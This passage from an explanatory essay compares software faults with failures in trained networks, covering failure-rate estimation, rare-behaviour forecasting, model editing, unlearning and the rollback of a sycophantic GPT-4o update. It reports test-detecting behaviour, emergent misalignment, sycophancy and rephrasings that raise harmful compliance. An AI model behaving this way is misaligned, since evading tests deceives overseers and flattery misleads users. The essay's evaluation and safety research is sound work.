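The bound applies to models after the first stage of training. A model later trained to answer "I don't know" can avoid the bound by giving up calibration. If the birthday model declines half of the questions about people it has never seen, its error rate falls from about 20% to about 10%. If it declines all of them, its errors on birthdays can disappear. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, accept that a well-aligned model should be poorly calibrated in this sense.

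Whether declining counts as a failure depends on the specification. OpenAI compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model fails slightly more often than the older one if every response without a correct answer counts as a failure (78% compared with 76%), but about a third as often if only false statements count.

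A developer can change a model's error rate without changing its parameters or training data. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each SimpleQA question twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. All four models made fewer errors this way, but they also gave fewer correct answers.

None of these measures of size works for a trained network the way lines of code work for a program. The number of parameters meets neither requirement. Errors per training example have no stable relation to failures, and adding clean text can lower their density without removing a planted behaviour. The share of facts that appear only once in the training data does predict a failure rate, but only for arbitrary facts and calibrated models. It does so without counting faults, by estimating how often a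 question will fall outside what the model has seen.

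## Failure rates over a distribution of inputs

A more general way to get a failure rate without counting faults is to draw inputs from the operational profile, run the system on each one and count the failures. The share of inputs that fail estimates the same sum as in the payroll example, Σ p(x) · f(x).

The tester needs realistic inputs and a way to judge the outputs, but does not need to see inside the system. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the UK, software shuts down the reactor when something goes wrong. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) reports that testers put this software through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support the claim that it fails at most once in 1,000 emergencies. The calculation would be the same for a trained network, because it does not depend on whether the behaviour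 came from a programmer or from training. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so the same input can cause a failure on one occasion and not on the next, and f(x) becomes a probability between 0 and 1.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose that a system passes N independent tests without failing. If its true failure rate were q, the chance of such a record would be (1 − q)^N. The 95% confidence limit is the value of q that makes this chance 5%, since any higher rate would make the record even less likely. For 3,000 tests,

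(1 − q)^3,000 = 0.05, so q ≈ 0.001.

The tests therefore support a failure rate below 0.1%. A billion uses could still produce up to a million failures, though the true number may be far smaller. Lowering that limit by a factor of ten takes ten times as many tests, which is why Littlewood and Strigini thought testing could not establish very low failure rates for programs either.

The calculation holds only if the test inputs have the same distribution as real use, the tests are independent, and someone notices every failure. A reactor protection system nearly meets these conditions. It restarts from the same state after each shutdown, and the right response to every simulated emergency is to shut down the reactor. A chatbot's answers are much harder to judge. If the judge notices only half of the failures, 3,000 tests with no noticed failures support an upper limit of 0.2% on the failure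 rate instead of 0.1%.

### Dividing the input space into cells

Testing a classifier on a photograph gives no information about slightly altered versions of it, and adversarial examples show that the classifier may get those wrong. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, propose a method that includes such neighbouring inputs in the failure rate:

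1. Divide all possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. The smallest distance between two differently labelled examples in the data shows how small the cells must be.
2. Estimate the probability Opᵢ that the next input will fall in cell i, by smoothing the distribution of the collected data.
3. Sample inputs from each cell and find the share λᵢ that the network gets wrong.
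4. Weight each cell by its use and add up the results:

λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ.

The result, λ, is the probability that the network misclassifies an input. Zhao and colleagues demonstrate the method on points in a square, which they divide into 250 × 250 cells. The network gets 0.30% of inputs wrong if every cell counts equally, and 0.49% if each cell is weighted by how often inputs fall in it. The weighted rate is higher because the network makes most of its mistakes near the middle of the square, where most inputs fall.

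However, the same network got 1.8% of ordinary test points wrong. If those points came from the operational profile, as the method assumes of its data, then 1.8% is a fair estimate of λ, and it is nearly four times the method's estimate. Part of the gap may come from cells that contain no data. The method labels such a cell by a majority vote of the network's own answers, so a network that is wrong throughout the cell counts as right. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that relying on this vote is a strong assumption if the network performs very badly in some regions.

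The number of cells becomes unmanageable when inputs have many dimensions. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and splitting the range of each number in two would give more than 10^924 cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore used another network to compress each photograph into 16 numbers. They divided the compressed space into cells and tested only the 23,000 most used, which took 6.74 seconds per cell, or about 43 hours. They estimated a failure rate of 23.4%, compared with an error rate of 8.5% on ordinary test photographs. They attribute such gaps to the tested network's weakness against small alterations. If real users seldom send photographs altered in this way, the 23.4% estimate is too high.

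In a 2021 follow-up, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues test a random sample instead of the most-used cells. Each sampled item is a photograph together with its close neighbours, and the estimate is an average weighted by use. Sampling makes it possible to state a margin of error without testing the whole space. The margin covers only sampling error, not errors in the estimated profile or in the test of each neighbourhood.

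### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Tests of language models typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while a popular model receives billions a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to bridge this gap by measuring how close each test query came to causing a failure. They call the probability that a query produces a certain unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. A probability of one in 100,000 will almost never show up in a single test. But if 100,000 queries each have that probability, the chance of at least one failure is

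1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000 ≈ 63%.

Jones and colleagues base their forecasts on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Based on the theory, they expect the highest score among n queries to rise linearly with ln n, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it.

Suppose, for example, that the highest probability is about 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. A straight line in the scores means that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, in this case two-thirds:

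| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 6.5% |

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, though 72% were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten.

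The new method was still more accurate than fitting a log-normal curve to all the queries. The log-normal fit missed by 2.4 powers of ten and underestimated 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output among as many as 500,000 queries. Forecasts made from 1,000 test queries missed by 1.3 powers of ten on average.

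Most of these tests used the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which the model's calculations provide directly. Estimating the probability of any harmful answer takes repeated sampling, which is slow when such answers are rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that checking one answer per request can miss most of the harmful requests a model will sometimes comply with. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, 313 harmful requests. It complied with 1.6% of them when it always chose the most probable next token. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74.0%.

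They reduce the number of samples with a technique called importance sampling. By changing the model's internal activity, they make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers often. They sample from this version and multiply each harmful answer by

(its probability under the original model) / (its probability under the unsafe version).

If the unsafe version complies in 20% of samples, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to give each of those answers, the original's failure rate is 20% / 2,000, or 0.01%. With 500 samples, the tester sees about 100 harmful answers from the unsafe version, but probably none from the original. Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with ordinary sampling. Unlike ordinary sampling, their method requires access to the weights. It also relies on another model to recognise harmful answers, and that model can make mistakes.

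Estimating failure rates with less computation let researchers compare different wordings of the same request. A chatbot rephrased each request in 25 ways that weren't meant to trick the model. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, one of the new wordings raised Llama-3.1-8B's probability of complying from about one in eight million to 28%. A low failure rate for one wording is therefore poor evidence about other wordings with the same meaning.

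Angell and colleagues also used estimates for 30% of the rephrased queries to predict the highest risks among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the split was random, so almost every query in the 70% had a rewording of the same request in the 30%. Holding out all the rewordings of some requests would have been a harder test.

### What counts as one trial

A failure rate also depends on what the tester treats as a single trial. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer in a minute or two, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, and each family repeats the same kind of task with small changes to the names, wording or layout. Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, they calculated how likely a model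 was to be right once, right four times out of four on the same question, and right in all 16 answers when each question in a family is asked four times.

| Model | One answer | Four answers to one question | All 16 answers to a family | All 16, if every answer were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
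| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23% |

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single answers but averaged 86% on whole families of 16 answers. Their failure rate is therefore about 3% or 14%, depending on whether a trial is one answer or a whole family.

The last column, which is the single-answer figure raised to the 16th power, is far too low because failures cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra got nearly every question either right on all tries or wrong on all tries. Asking it the same 300 questions ten times would therefore not give 3,000 independent trials.

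The clusters of failures are narrow. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four questions. A model that fails one question usually succeeds on close variants, so these failures seem to have more specific causes than a lack of the skill the family tests. Different models often failed on the same variant. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models got the same question wrong at least once, while the other three questions caused few failures.

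These figures don't measure failure rates in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several earlier models had failed it in four tries, so the questions are probably harder for models than most that people find equally easy. They also count refusals as failures. Without its refusals, Claude Opus 5.5 would score 67.4% on families instead of 63.0%.

### Failures per minute of work

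AI agents work through tasks that take many steps, so a trial could be a step, a minute of work or a whole task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed measuring failures per unit of task length. He used data from the research organisation METR on agents attempting 170 tasks, mostly in software. The length of a task is the time a person needs for it, however long the agent takes. If an agent fails at a constant rate per minute of task length, its chance of completing a task of length t is

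2^(−t/h),

where h is the agent's half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR put h at 59 minutes, so Ord's formula gives a 25% chance on a task of nearly two hours. It gives an 80% chance at 19 minutes, close to METR's own estimate of 15, and a 99% chance only for tasks of about 50 seconds. Ord suggests that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents seldom recover from earlier mistakes.

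*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports, from 10,664 runs, that success declines geometrically as tasks get longer, but the speed of the decline differed among the three types of task it tested. Success fell fastest on tasks where one wrong edit spoils every later step. Describing an agent's reliability would therefore require a separate half-life for each type of task.

Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data,

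e^(−(t/s)^k),

where s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k = 1, and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord that agents probably become less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

But Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that these curves cannot settle the question, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of the tasks and 100 minutes on the other half. Its overall success rate is 72% on 10-minute tasks, 56% on 20-minute tasks and 41% on 40-minute tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, the success rate would fall from 56% at 20 minutes to 31% at 40 minutes. So the failure rate seems to decline with time, although it is constant on every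 task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original analysis.

Running each task several times helps separate the two explanations because it shows how much tasks differ. Ruiqi Zhao found no evidence of a declining failure rate in METR's repeated runs, and the data suggested a rising rate for some leading models. This interpretation assumes that the early steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short task.

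That assumption failed in four experiments on chains of simple arithmetic. In one, the open model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when it had 48. In a later experiment, most of this effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model showed a larger drop between tasks of 48 and 96 steps. The failure rate on short tasks may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on longer ones, even if the steps are identical.

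### When tests do not match use

The bound based on a fault count needed assumption (b), that the operational profile is stable. Direct measurement needs it too. A tester who knows how the profile has changed can sometimes correct for it without starting again. Bishop and Povyakalo divide use into classes, such as different kinds of emergency in a power station. Let nᵢ be the number of tests in class i, all without failure, and pᵢ the class's share of actual use. With 95% confidence,

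failure rate ≤ (largest value of pᵢ/nᵢ) · ln(1/0.05).

If each class's share of the tests matches its share of use, pᵢ/nᵢ is 1/N for every class, and 3,000 tests give a limit of 0.1%. In one example, testers spread 3,000 tests over five classes and give the rarest class only six, because they expect it to make up 0.2% of use. In actual use it makes up 10.2%, and the most common class makes up correspondingly less. The limit then rises by a factor of 51, to 5.1%.

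The formula is conservative, and the exact limit in this case is 4.0%. Six tests without failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% within the class, and 39% of 10.2% is 4.0%. Adding 300 tests to the rare class lowers the limit to 0.22%. Adding 300 to each of the five classes brings it back to 0.1%, and that limit holds as long as no class's share of use exceeds its expected share by more than ten percentage points.

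Someone testing a chatbot could use this correction if, for example, the share of medical questions rises. If people start using the chatbot for something nobody tested, nᵢ is zero for that use, and a cautious tester has to assume that the chatbot always fails at it.

The correction assumes that each class of inputs has a fixed failure rate, so it does not help when the inputs within a class change. Users who want a model to fail will look for wordings that make it fail, and a request that almost never succeeds in one wording may often succeed in another. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model's answers. For someone who keeps trying, the failure rate should be measured over the whole search, because even a small chance per attempt adds up.

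A model may also recognise a test, perhaps because the scenario looks artificial, and behave better than it would in real use. Whatever reveals the test is part of the input, so all N tests fall in one class and all real use in another, and no number of tests puts an upper limit on the failure rate in use. Written programs can have this problem too. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. But somebody had written that software, and an inspector with the code could look for the part that detected a test.

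To learn about failures in use, a tester needs inputs that the model cannot distinguish from real ones. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the forecasts on live queries after release, which would provide such inputs and show changes in the profile as they happen.

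## Locating and removing faults in the weights

Measuring a failure rate does nothing to lower it. That takes corrections. Assumption (a), that correcting one fault leaves the others as they were, holds for the payroll fault because three things are true of it:

1. The failure is confined to a few inputs. Only people who worked exactly 40 hours miss their bonus.
2. The cause sits in a small part of the system, a single comparison.
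3. A programmer can correct it without affecting anything else.

A fault in a trained network can have a narrow effect, a small cause or an easy fix without having the other two. Most of the models that Kelly and colleagues tested failed one spatial reasoning question at least once, but rarely failed its close variants. That failure is narrow, but we can't tell from it which weights are responsible or how to correct it. A small change can also cause a broad failure, since setting a single weight to zero can ruin everything a language model writes. And developers can reduce a failure that appears in many kinds of conversation, such as a tendency to agree with users' mistakes, by retraining the network without locating the cause, and with little measured harm to its other abilities.

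### Causes that sit in a few weights

Glitch tokens are the closest match to the payroll fault. A language model has a vocabulary of tokens, and each token has its own row of weights, which training adjusts mainly when the token appears in the text. Developers fix the vocabulary before training and may draw it from different text. If a token hardly ever appears in training, its row stays close to its random starting values, and the model can behave erratically when a user types that token. The best-known example is "_SolidGoldMagikarp". In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) found such tokens in a wide range of models, partly by inspecting the weights.

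All three claims hold for an untrained token. Few texts contain it, its row of weights is in a known place, and a developer can have the string split into other tokens without affecting texts that don't contain the string. But this fault comes from a lack of training, which leaves visible traces in the weights. Most failures come from weights that training did adjust, and those are much harder to recognise as wrong.

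The most extreme case of a small cause is the "super weight", a single weight whose removal can destroy a model's ability to write text, as reported in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). According to Apple, where the researchers worked, Llama-7B has one such weight among its roughly seven billion, and Phi-3-mini has six. Without its super weight, Llama-7B writes nothing meaningful and does no better than guessing on standard tests. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights, including some larger than the super weight, does little damage.

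The super weight produces one very large value early in the network, and later layers carry that value forward regardless of the prompt. The value lowers the probability of common filler words such as "the", so without it the model predicts them in place of words that carry meaning.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed the published super weights in five models and ruined all five. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so a model that guesses evenly among 100 tokens has a perplexity of 100. They found no effect in five other models and concluded that the phenomenon is not universal. But they had picked the weights in those five by size alone, and the original study had already shown that large weights are mostly harmless to remove.

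Weights therefore differ in importance even more than Adams's faults did. Even if someone could measure the proportion of wrong weights in a network, it would give almost no information about failures, because thousands of wrong weights may be harmless while a single one may ruin every answer.

Knowing which weights matter also doesn't show where to make a correction. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 largest weights of the smaller OLMo-1B on a multiple-choice test, and accuracy fell from 60.7% to 26.3%, about chance level. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer instead raised accuracy to 64.2%.

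Some chatbots mistakenly treat 9.8 as less than 9.11. In 2024 the research organisation Transluce traced this error in a small Llama model to a few groups of neurons, including some that respond to Bible verses and to the September 11 attacks. Verse 9:8 does come before verse 9:11, and 8 September before 11 September. Switching off these neurons helped the model compare the numbers correctly. But the same neurons presumably help with questions about scripture and dates, so switching them off permanently could cause other errors.

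Researchers have since traced more complicated mechanisms in larger models. *J-Space* (2026) recounts how Anthropic traced multi-step reasoning and rhyme planning inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that, in models built from many sub-networks called experts, a very small number of them are pivotal.

Other researchers try to reconstruct a design for trained networks, which come without one. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes one method that reconstructs complete programs from weights compiled by Tracr, and another that extracts readable programs from small transformers trained on simple algorithmic tasks. It adds that the clearest way to check whether a tool has found the right part of a network is still to test it on networks whose mechanism is known by construction. A tool's findings about a chatbot can't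 be checked this way, because the chatbot's mechanism isn't known in advance.

### Editing a single fact

Model editing tries to correct a network much as a programmer corrects a line. The best-known method, ROME, comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle, it works as follows:

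1. Find where the model recalls the fact. Run it on "The Space Needle is in downtown", then run it again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so that "Seattle" becomes unlikely. Repeat the noisy run many times, each time restoring the original values at one layer and one word, and see how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers. In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average over 1,000 facts. Restoring a single middle layer at the last token of the subject's name brought back 8.7 of them.
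2. Treat a matrix of weights W in such a layer as a memory. It turns an input pattern k, the key, into an output pattern Wk, the value. Record the key k* that stands for the Space Needle, and search for a value v* that would make the model answer "Paris".
3. Change W so that k* produces v*.

The last step has an exact solution:

new W = W + (v* − Wk*) · (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*),

where C describes which keys are common in ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia. Multiplying the new matrix by k* gives Wk* + (v* − Wk*), which is v*. For any other key k, the output moves in the same direction by a fraction

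(k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

of the intended change. Take keys with only two numbers, and let C have no effect. If k* is (1, 0), the key (0, 1) gives a fraction of zero and its output stays the same. The key (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.6, so a different subject receives 60% of the change meant for the Space Needle. In a network whose features overlap, as in superposition, an edit to one key will disturb others.

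Meng and colleagues measured this disturbance in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, by inserting 2,000 false statements one at a time. The first two columns give the share of cases in which the model preferred the new answer to the old one. The last column gives the share of prompts about similar subjects on which it still preferred the right answer.

| Method | Edited statement | Rewordings of it | Similar subjects |
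|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

After fine-tuning, which means further training on a small set of examples, the model got at least 73% of the prompts about similar subjects wrong. Limiting the size of the changes prevented most of this damage, but then the edit worked on fewer than half of the rewordings. ROME did well on both, though the model still got at least 4% of the prompts about similar subjects wrong. An edit also works in one direction only. If one edit teaches the model that the Space Needle is in Seattle, a second is needed to teach it that the landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle, so what a user would report as one error takes two corrections.

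ROME's success in editing a fact does not show that it found where the fact was stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Tracing placed many of them outside the layers that ROME and its successor edit, yet the edits worked. ROME achieved at least 96% of the possible change at every layer tested except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised that only to 94.8%.

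Nearly all the edits succeeded, which left little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of connection with other editing methods, models and measures of success. They did find a modest connection in a version of the task designed to resemble the tracing procedure, but even there, always editing the same early-to-middle layers worked better than using tracing to choose them.

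A programmer corrects the fault in the payroll program where it occurs. But someone can override a fact in GPT-J by editing any of many layers, including ones that seem to play little part in recalling it, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the edited weights contained the fault. As with Wolfram's machine that turned 7 into 9, several different changes would stop the failure, and nothing in the network distinguishes one of them as the correction.

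### Thousands of edits

A program such as sqlglot can take thousands of changes in 18 months, but damage tends to accumulate when a network's weights are edited repeatedly. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) describes how later edits make the model forget earlier ones and how its general abilities decline, sometimes until it is unusable.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, made 10,000 edits to the eight-billion-parameter version of LLaMA3 in batches of 100. With MEMIT, ROME's successor for editing many facts at once, scores on general language tests fell to nearly zero after 3,000 edits. With AlphaEdit, a method designed for long series of edits, scores held up until about 8,000. On one of the two sets of facts, the model gave the desired answer to 35.67% of the edited questions before editing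 and 0.08% after editing with MEMIT.

To explain the collapse, Zhang and colleagues split each weight matrix into simple mappings,

W = Σ σᵢ · uᵢvᵢᵀ,

where each term responds to one direction of input, vᵢ, and produces one direction of output, uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. Keeping only the strongest mappings, which together make up 5% of the total strength, preserved 62.6% of the model's performance. Random disturbances to the strongest mappings did severe harm, while equally large disturbances to the weakest did almost none. In a series of 2,000 edits with MEMIT, performance held up for the first 1,000 and then fell quickly as the strongest mappings turned away from their original directions.

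Their remedy, REVIVE, removes from each edit the part that would alter the strongest mappings. With it, models kept about 86% of their general performance after 10,000 edits. So the interference depends partly on the editing method, and better methods reduce it. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) similarly finds that several methods that remain stable over long series of edits share a normalisation step and collapse immediately without it.

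Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, offer a different explanation. They argue that an edit does the most harm in the directions where a layer's activity is normally weak, because even a small disturbance there is large by comparison. Zhang and colleagues have more direct evidence, since they deliberately disturbed particular mappings and then prevented the collapse by protecting them. Ren and colleagues rely mainly on correlations, which are strong for ROME and absent for AlphaEdit, and they call their theory a falsifiable hypothesis.

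Their measurements are useful whichever explanation is right. They let each model write out a full answer and had another model judge it, a harder test than asking which of two answers is more probable. These are the scores, out of 100, for a reasoning model with eight billion parameters:

| Method | Edited facts, one edit | Edited facts, series of edits | Unrelated questions, one edit | Unrelated questions, series of edits |
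|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| ROME | 36.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.0 | 46.0 | 13.5 | 8.0 |
| SCR | 85.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 15.5 |

The model lost most of its score on unrelated questions after even one ROME edit. AlphaEdit did much less harm, and the model kept almost all of its mathematical ability after 100 edits. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) also found AlphaEdit the most stable method for medical facts, while the accuracy of LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, was close to zero after 50 to 100 updates.

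SCR does best because it does not change the weights. It stores the new facts as text, looks up the relevant ones for each question and adds them to the prompt, which makes answers slower. This prevents many failures but does not remove their cause.

### Repair with a guarantee

ROME and its successors are designed to leave other behaviour unchanged but cannot guarantee it. Provable repair, a separate line of research, gives mathematical guarantees about a network's outputs on inputs specified in advance. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes a method that takes a set of regions in input space and a requirement on the outputs, for example that one class must always score higher than another. The method finds the smallest change to a chosen layer that makes the network meet the requirement throughout those regions.

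A region contains infinitely many inputs, so the method cannot check each one. It relies on the fact that many networks are piecewise linear, which means the input space divides into pieces, and within each piece the output changes at a constant rate in any given direction. If the right class leads by 0.2 at one end of a line within a piece and by 0.5 at the other, its lead stays between 0.2 and 0.5 along the whole line. Likewise, if the right class leads at every corner of a region within a piece, it leads throughout that region, so the method only has to correct the corners.

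The repair guarantee covers only the specified regions. Choosing the smallest change to the weights is meant to limit side effects, but even a tiny change can have a huge effect on the outputs, as it does with super weights. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) adds a guarantee that the repair stays local, for networks built from ReLU neurons, a standard piecewise-linear kind.

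Someone must also be able to write the requirement as a region with corners. This is feasible for a network with a few numerical inputs, such as one that helps aircraft avoid collisions, but nobody can describe "all requests for dangerous advice" this way.

Scale is the other obstacle. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* notes that related work, which proves a network's accuracy or properties of its internal circuits, is still limited to small models because the techniques are hard to extend to modern transformers. *WARP* (2026) brings guaranteed repair to transformers that process text. *RepTran* (2026) searches for changes that correct the failures, without a guarantee. The paper leaves open whether this search would work on models with billions of parameters or finish in a practical amount of time.

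### What retraining changes elsewhere

Developers more often correct a model by training it further, which can change every weight. The new version may then fail on inputs that the old one handled correctly, and engineers call these failures regressions. An overall score can hide them. If a model gets 90 of 100 questions right before retraining and 92 after, it may have gained two correct answers and lost none, or gained eight and lost six. If the score falls, the share of questions that regressed is at least as large as the fall.

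Lingjiao Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), asked two released versions of GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. The March 2023 version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%, so at least 33% of the questions went from right to wrong. Over the same months, the older GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task. GPT-4's decline was partly a side effect of a change in how it followed instructions, since it had become less responsive to requests to reason step by step.

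Side effects can also extend to behaviour unrelated to the training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer did not mention. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave hostile or harmful answers to ordinary questions. On eight questions selected for this test, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

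*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that Betley and colleagues saw the effect in several models, most clearly in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when they trained models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material, so neither insecure code nor fine-tuning alone can explain it. The models seem to have generalised from the intention implied by the answers.

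These experiments violate assumption (a) in a way that has no close parallel in the payroll program. Fixing the comparison sign can disturb only the code that uses its result, and a programmer can trace that code. But nobody could have read the 6,000 coding examples and predicted which answers to unrelated questions would change. Betley and colleagues added a bad behaviour rather than correcting one, so their result shows how far a narrow change can spread, but not how often ordinary corrections spread.

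### Withdrawing an update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when the developers tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably added to the problem because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

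The tests before release and a trial with a small number of users mostly looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company decided to go ahead. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the developers changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

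On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) likened OpenAI's account to an engineering report on a service outage, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug". OpenAI replaced all the weights with an older set rather than correcting a specific fault, as in the payroll program, so it removed any improvements from the update along with the sycophancy. A programmer who finds one bad change among several can usually remove it and keep the rest. Here, the harm seems to have come from the changes in combination, and training had already blended them into a single set of weights.

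Rollback has a great advantage over retraining because people have already used the restored version. Its old record applies again, as long as the system around the model and the way people use it have not changed.

### Gone or only suppressed

When a programmer replaces `>` with `>=`, the old comparison is gone from the program, but a network that has stopped showing a behaviour may still contain what produced it. OpenAI's emergency change to the system prompt only suppressed the unwanted behaviour, since the weights stayed the same until the rollback.

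It is harder to tell whether retraining has removed a fault or only suppressed it. One test is to see how easily the behaviour returns. Suppose a developer trains a model to stop giving 1,000 people's birthdays, and a tester then retrains it on 800 of them. If the model can then give the other 200, those birthdays must have stayed in the weights, because nobody can work out one person's birthday from another's.

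Deeb and Roger (2024) used this design in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They applied existing methods for making a model "unlearn" facts, then fine-tuned the model on some of those facts and tested it on the rest. For facts learned in pretraining, this recovered 88% of the model's accuracy before unlearning. Most of the knowledge was therefore still in the weights, and unlearning had mainly blocked access to it.

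Direct edits can also leave the original weights recoverable. A ROME edit adds a rank-one matrix to those weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this structure to identify the edited layer, and the edited weights to identify the kind of fact involved. Anyone who can reconstruct the added matrix can subtract it to restore the original weights.

Suppressing a fault rather than removing it matters for a failure rate because later training may undo the suppression. A developer who fine-tunes a model for an unrelated purpose could bring back a behaviour that earlier tests had found absent. The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes narrow fine-tuning as eroding safety alignment, which suggests this kind of return. An old fault can also return in written code, for example when someone restores an earlier file, but not because a programmer worked on something else.

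Some corrections remove the training examples behind a fault instead of suppressing its effects. OpenAI did this after the trouble with goblins, when it removed creature words from later training data. A network trained from the start without certain facts can't quickly relearn them, because it never learned them, but this remedy requires a whole new training run.

### Corrections that generalise

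Written code does not fully satisfy assumption (a) either, because fixes introduced new faults in the software Adams studied. A fair comparison should therefore treat correction as imperfect in both code and networks.

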